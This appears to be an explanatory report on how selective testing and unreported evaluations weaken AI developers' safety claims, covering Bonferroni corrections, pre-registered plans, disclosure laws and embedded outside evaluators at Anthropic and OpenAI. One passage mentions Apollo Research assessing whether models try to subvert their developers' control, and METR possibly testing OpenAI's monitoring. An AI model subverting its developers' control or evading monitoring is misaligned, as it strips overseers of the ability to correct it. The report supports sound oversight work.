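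Of the other three claims, only the second-place model's lead of 3.26 standard errors remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for 27 versions of the test. Yang and Chen could not assess this lead with their own statistical model, which assumed correlations that did not fit two competitors so similar. On a newer edition of the leaderboard, a fourth-place model led by 3.01 standard errors and passed every version of the test.

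The 391 failures mostly reflect how crowded the leaderboard was. The audit compared neighbouring models, which have the closest scores, so readers may still be able to distinguish a model in tenth place from one in two-hundredth. The audit also isn't evidence that anyone tested hidden versions. Yang and Chen did not correct for having looked at 394 pairs. A Bonferroni correction would require a lead of about 3.7 standard errors, and none of the three remaining claims reaches it.

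The guarantee requires a fixed set of versions, which is a more serious limit for safety claims. It does not cover a developer who looks at the benchmark results, trains a new version to improve them and tests again. Developers often work this way, and the number of versions alone is then not enough to determine the correction. Yang and Chen therefore recommend that leaderboard operators ask for the number of versions and a record that the developer fixed the set before seeing any feedback from the benchmark.

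### Registering a plan

A developer can avoid the need for such guesses by publishing a dated plan before it runs the tests. For the ten benchmarks, the plan would need to specify:

- the version of each model, the benchmarks and the number of prompts;
- how many prompts, tools and attempts the evaluators will use to draw out a capability;
- the threshold or margin, and the significance level;
- which results would support the claim, for example one improvement after Holm's correction, or a pass on every test;
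- what the developer will do about grading errors, refusals and failed runs.

The most important thing for the plan to specify is which result will count as success. If it only lists ten benchmarks, the developer can still claim success when any one of them improves or when the average does. If it names the average, a reader can judge that one test at the 5% significance level and treat the ten separate results as supplementary.

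Evidence from medicine suggests that registration changes what researchers report. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, studied 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to name that outcome in advance. Other things also changed, including the treatments available for comparison, so registration may not explain the whole fall.

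A list of every evaluation is a weaker substitute for a plan written beforehand, because a developer can write the list after seeing the results. It still shows readers what the developer left out. But a company may run thousands of automated tests during training, and a correction for all of them would be far too strict. With 1,000 tests, the new model in the example could give no more than 13 harmful answers, compared with the old model's 50, to pass the corrected threshold. Readers need to know which of those tests the developer could have used as evidence for the claim, and a plan written beforehand is the best way to show this.

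Random samples of a model's outputs let readers check whether the grading was sensible and whether the model understood the task. A developer could hide problems with either by showing only its favourite examples. The samples don't help with unpublished benchmarks unless some are drawn from those too. Small samples can also miss common faults. A fault that affects 10% of outputs has a 59% chance of being absent from a random sample of five, and it takes 29 outputs to bring that chance below 5%.

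### What reporting rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a full list of tests. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to define in advance what level of risk they will accept. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model, including the results of their severe-risk evaluations and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The public gets at most a summary of this report, and the code doesn't require developers to publish a list of everything they tried.

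California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer can comply without listing every test behind a summary. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban might cover a developer who hid a clearly relevant failure, but the law doesn't define which unreported tests would make a statement misleading.

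Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that OpenAI has presented its arrangements with outside assessors as fulfilling its part of the accord. Working with an evaluator does not by itself oblige a company to disclose the evaluations it left out.

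STREAM is a voluntary reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025 for chemical and biological evaluations. Its criteria cover how each test relates to a threat, how its makers built and graded it, how hard the evaluators tried to draw out the capability, and how uncertain the scores are. These details would help readers repeat or criticise a published test. But the criteria apply to the evaluations a report describes, so a developer could meet them for each one and still leave out others it ran.

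None of the four, then, is known to oblige a developer to tell the public which evaluations it ran and left out.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Someone with access to a company's records could count the hidden tests without publishing their contents. Until recently, outside evaluators could rarely do this. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers had only days with a model before its release, and often shared one connection with usage limits. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at the evaluator METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

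In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a six-member METR team access similar to an employee's. METR publishes its own conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto them, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

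The first large assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

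Redaction mattered much less in an earlier exercise with four companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

METR's access revealed an omission that readers of the public documents could not have found. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

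Anthropic gave the more reassuring impression without switching tests, by leaving out the uncertainty around one estimate. That uncertainty is what a reader most needs to judge a claim that something has been ruled out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

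### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms differ between them:

| Assessor | Work | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Two reports |
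| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and possibly a test of its monitoring | Own assessment |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of internal alignment evaluations | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Findings as the work progresses, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's assignment is the most relevant to hidden tests because its staff will examine evaluations that OpenAI uses internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December, with access to a few models, selected evaluations and many transcripts from earlier runs. Transluce can request more, and will publish what it requested, which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Readers will know that evidence is missing even if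 they can't see it.

OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so if the released version was chosen over internal versions, readers won't see how they compared. The oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo's staff learn something from an OpenAI employee, they can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these limits as essential to the agreement.

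Critics consider the access too narrow. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Access to employees and messages matters because the only record of a discarded test may be a message or someone's memory.

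*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for a security flaw. But if the developer fixes the model after a failed test and the assessor runs the test again, the model gets an extra chance to pass. The report should give both results, and ideally the second test should use new prompts.

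Outside evaluators also choose what to report after seeing results, so the same statistical problem applies to them. Apollo Research has reduced it somewhat by naming, before it starts, the four questions it will examine, but it has not published a numerical threshold for answering them. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what evaluators should see or report.

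### Objections to fuller disclosure

AI models change so quickly that a testing plan can be out of date within months. A benchmark may become too easy, or a new model may have an ability that nobody planned to test. A developer can deal with much of this by publicly amending the plan before it sees the relevant results. SB 53 similarly requires developers to publish any material change to their safety frameworks, and the reason for it, within 30 days.

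Some changes to the analysis are justified even after the results are in. For example, the evaluators may discover that a grader marked correct refusals as harmful answers, which would make the originally planned analysis less accurate. The developer can then report both the planned analysis and the corrected one, and readers can adjust for two tests. In the ten-benchmark example, this adjustment raises the improvement needed on one benchmark only from 3.1 points to 3.7. No adjustment is needed if both analyses lead to the same conclusion at the original significance level.

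Developers have a reason to withhold the tasks, because publishing detailed results can be dangerous, but readers need only the number of candidate tests and the reported test's p-value to apply a Bonferroni correction. If a claim requires the model to pass every test, reporting that it passed 11 of 12 is enough to show that the claim fails. If the testing plan is sensitive, the developer can give a dated copy to a regulator or an outside evaluator, who later confirms whether the developer followed it.

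Rubin objects that unreported tests do not change the error rate of a claim about one named test. This supports precise wording more than it supports leaving tests unreported, because a developer who relies on it would have to say "safer on this benchmark" and give up the broader claim of being safer overall.

A harder problem is that a developer can run the tests privately, see which ones the model passes, and then register a plan to run only those. Nobody outside the company could tell this plan from an honest one. The remedy is to test the model on material the developer has never had. If an outside evaluator writes 500 new prompts of the same kind after the developer has made its claim, and commits to publishing the result whatever it is, the usual 5% false positive rate applies however many tests the developer ran before. Finding a weakness on a benchmark the developer never mentioned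 still requires a complete list of the tests that were run, or an evaluator with access to the company's records.
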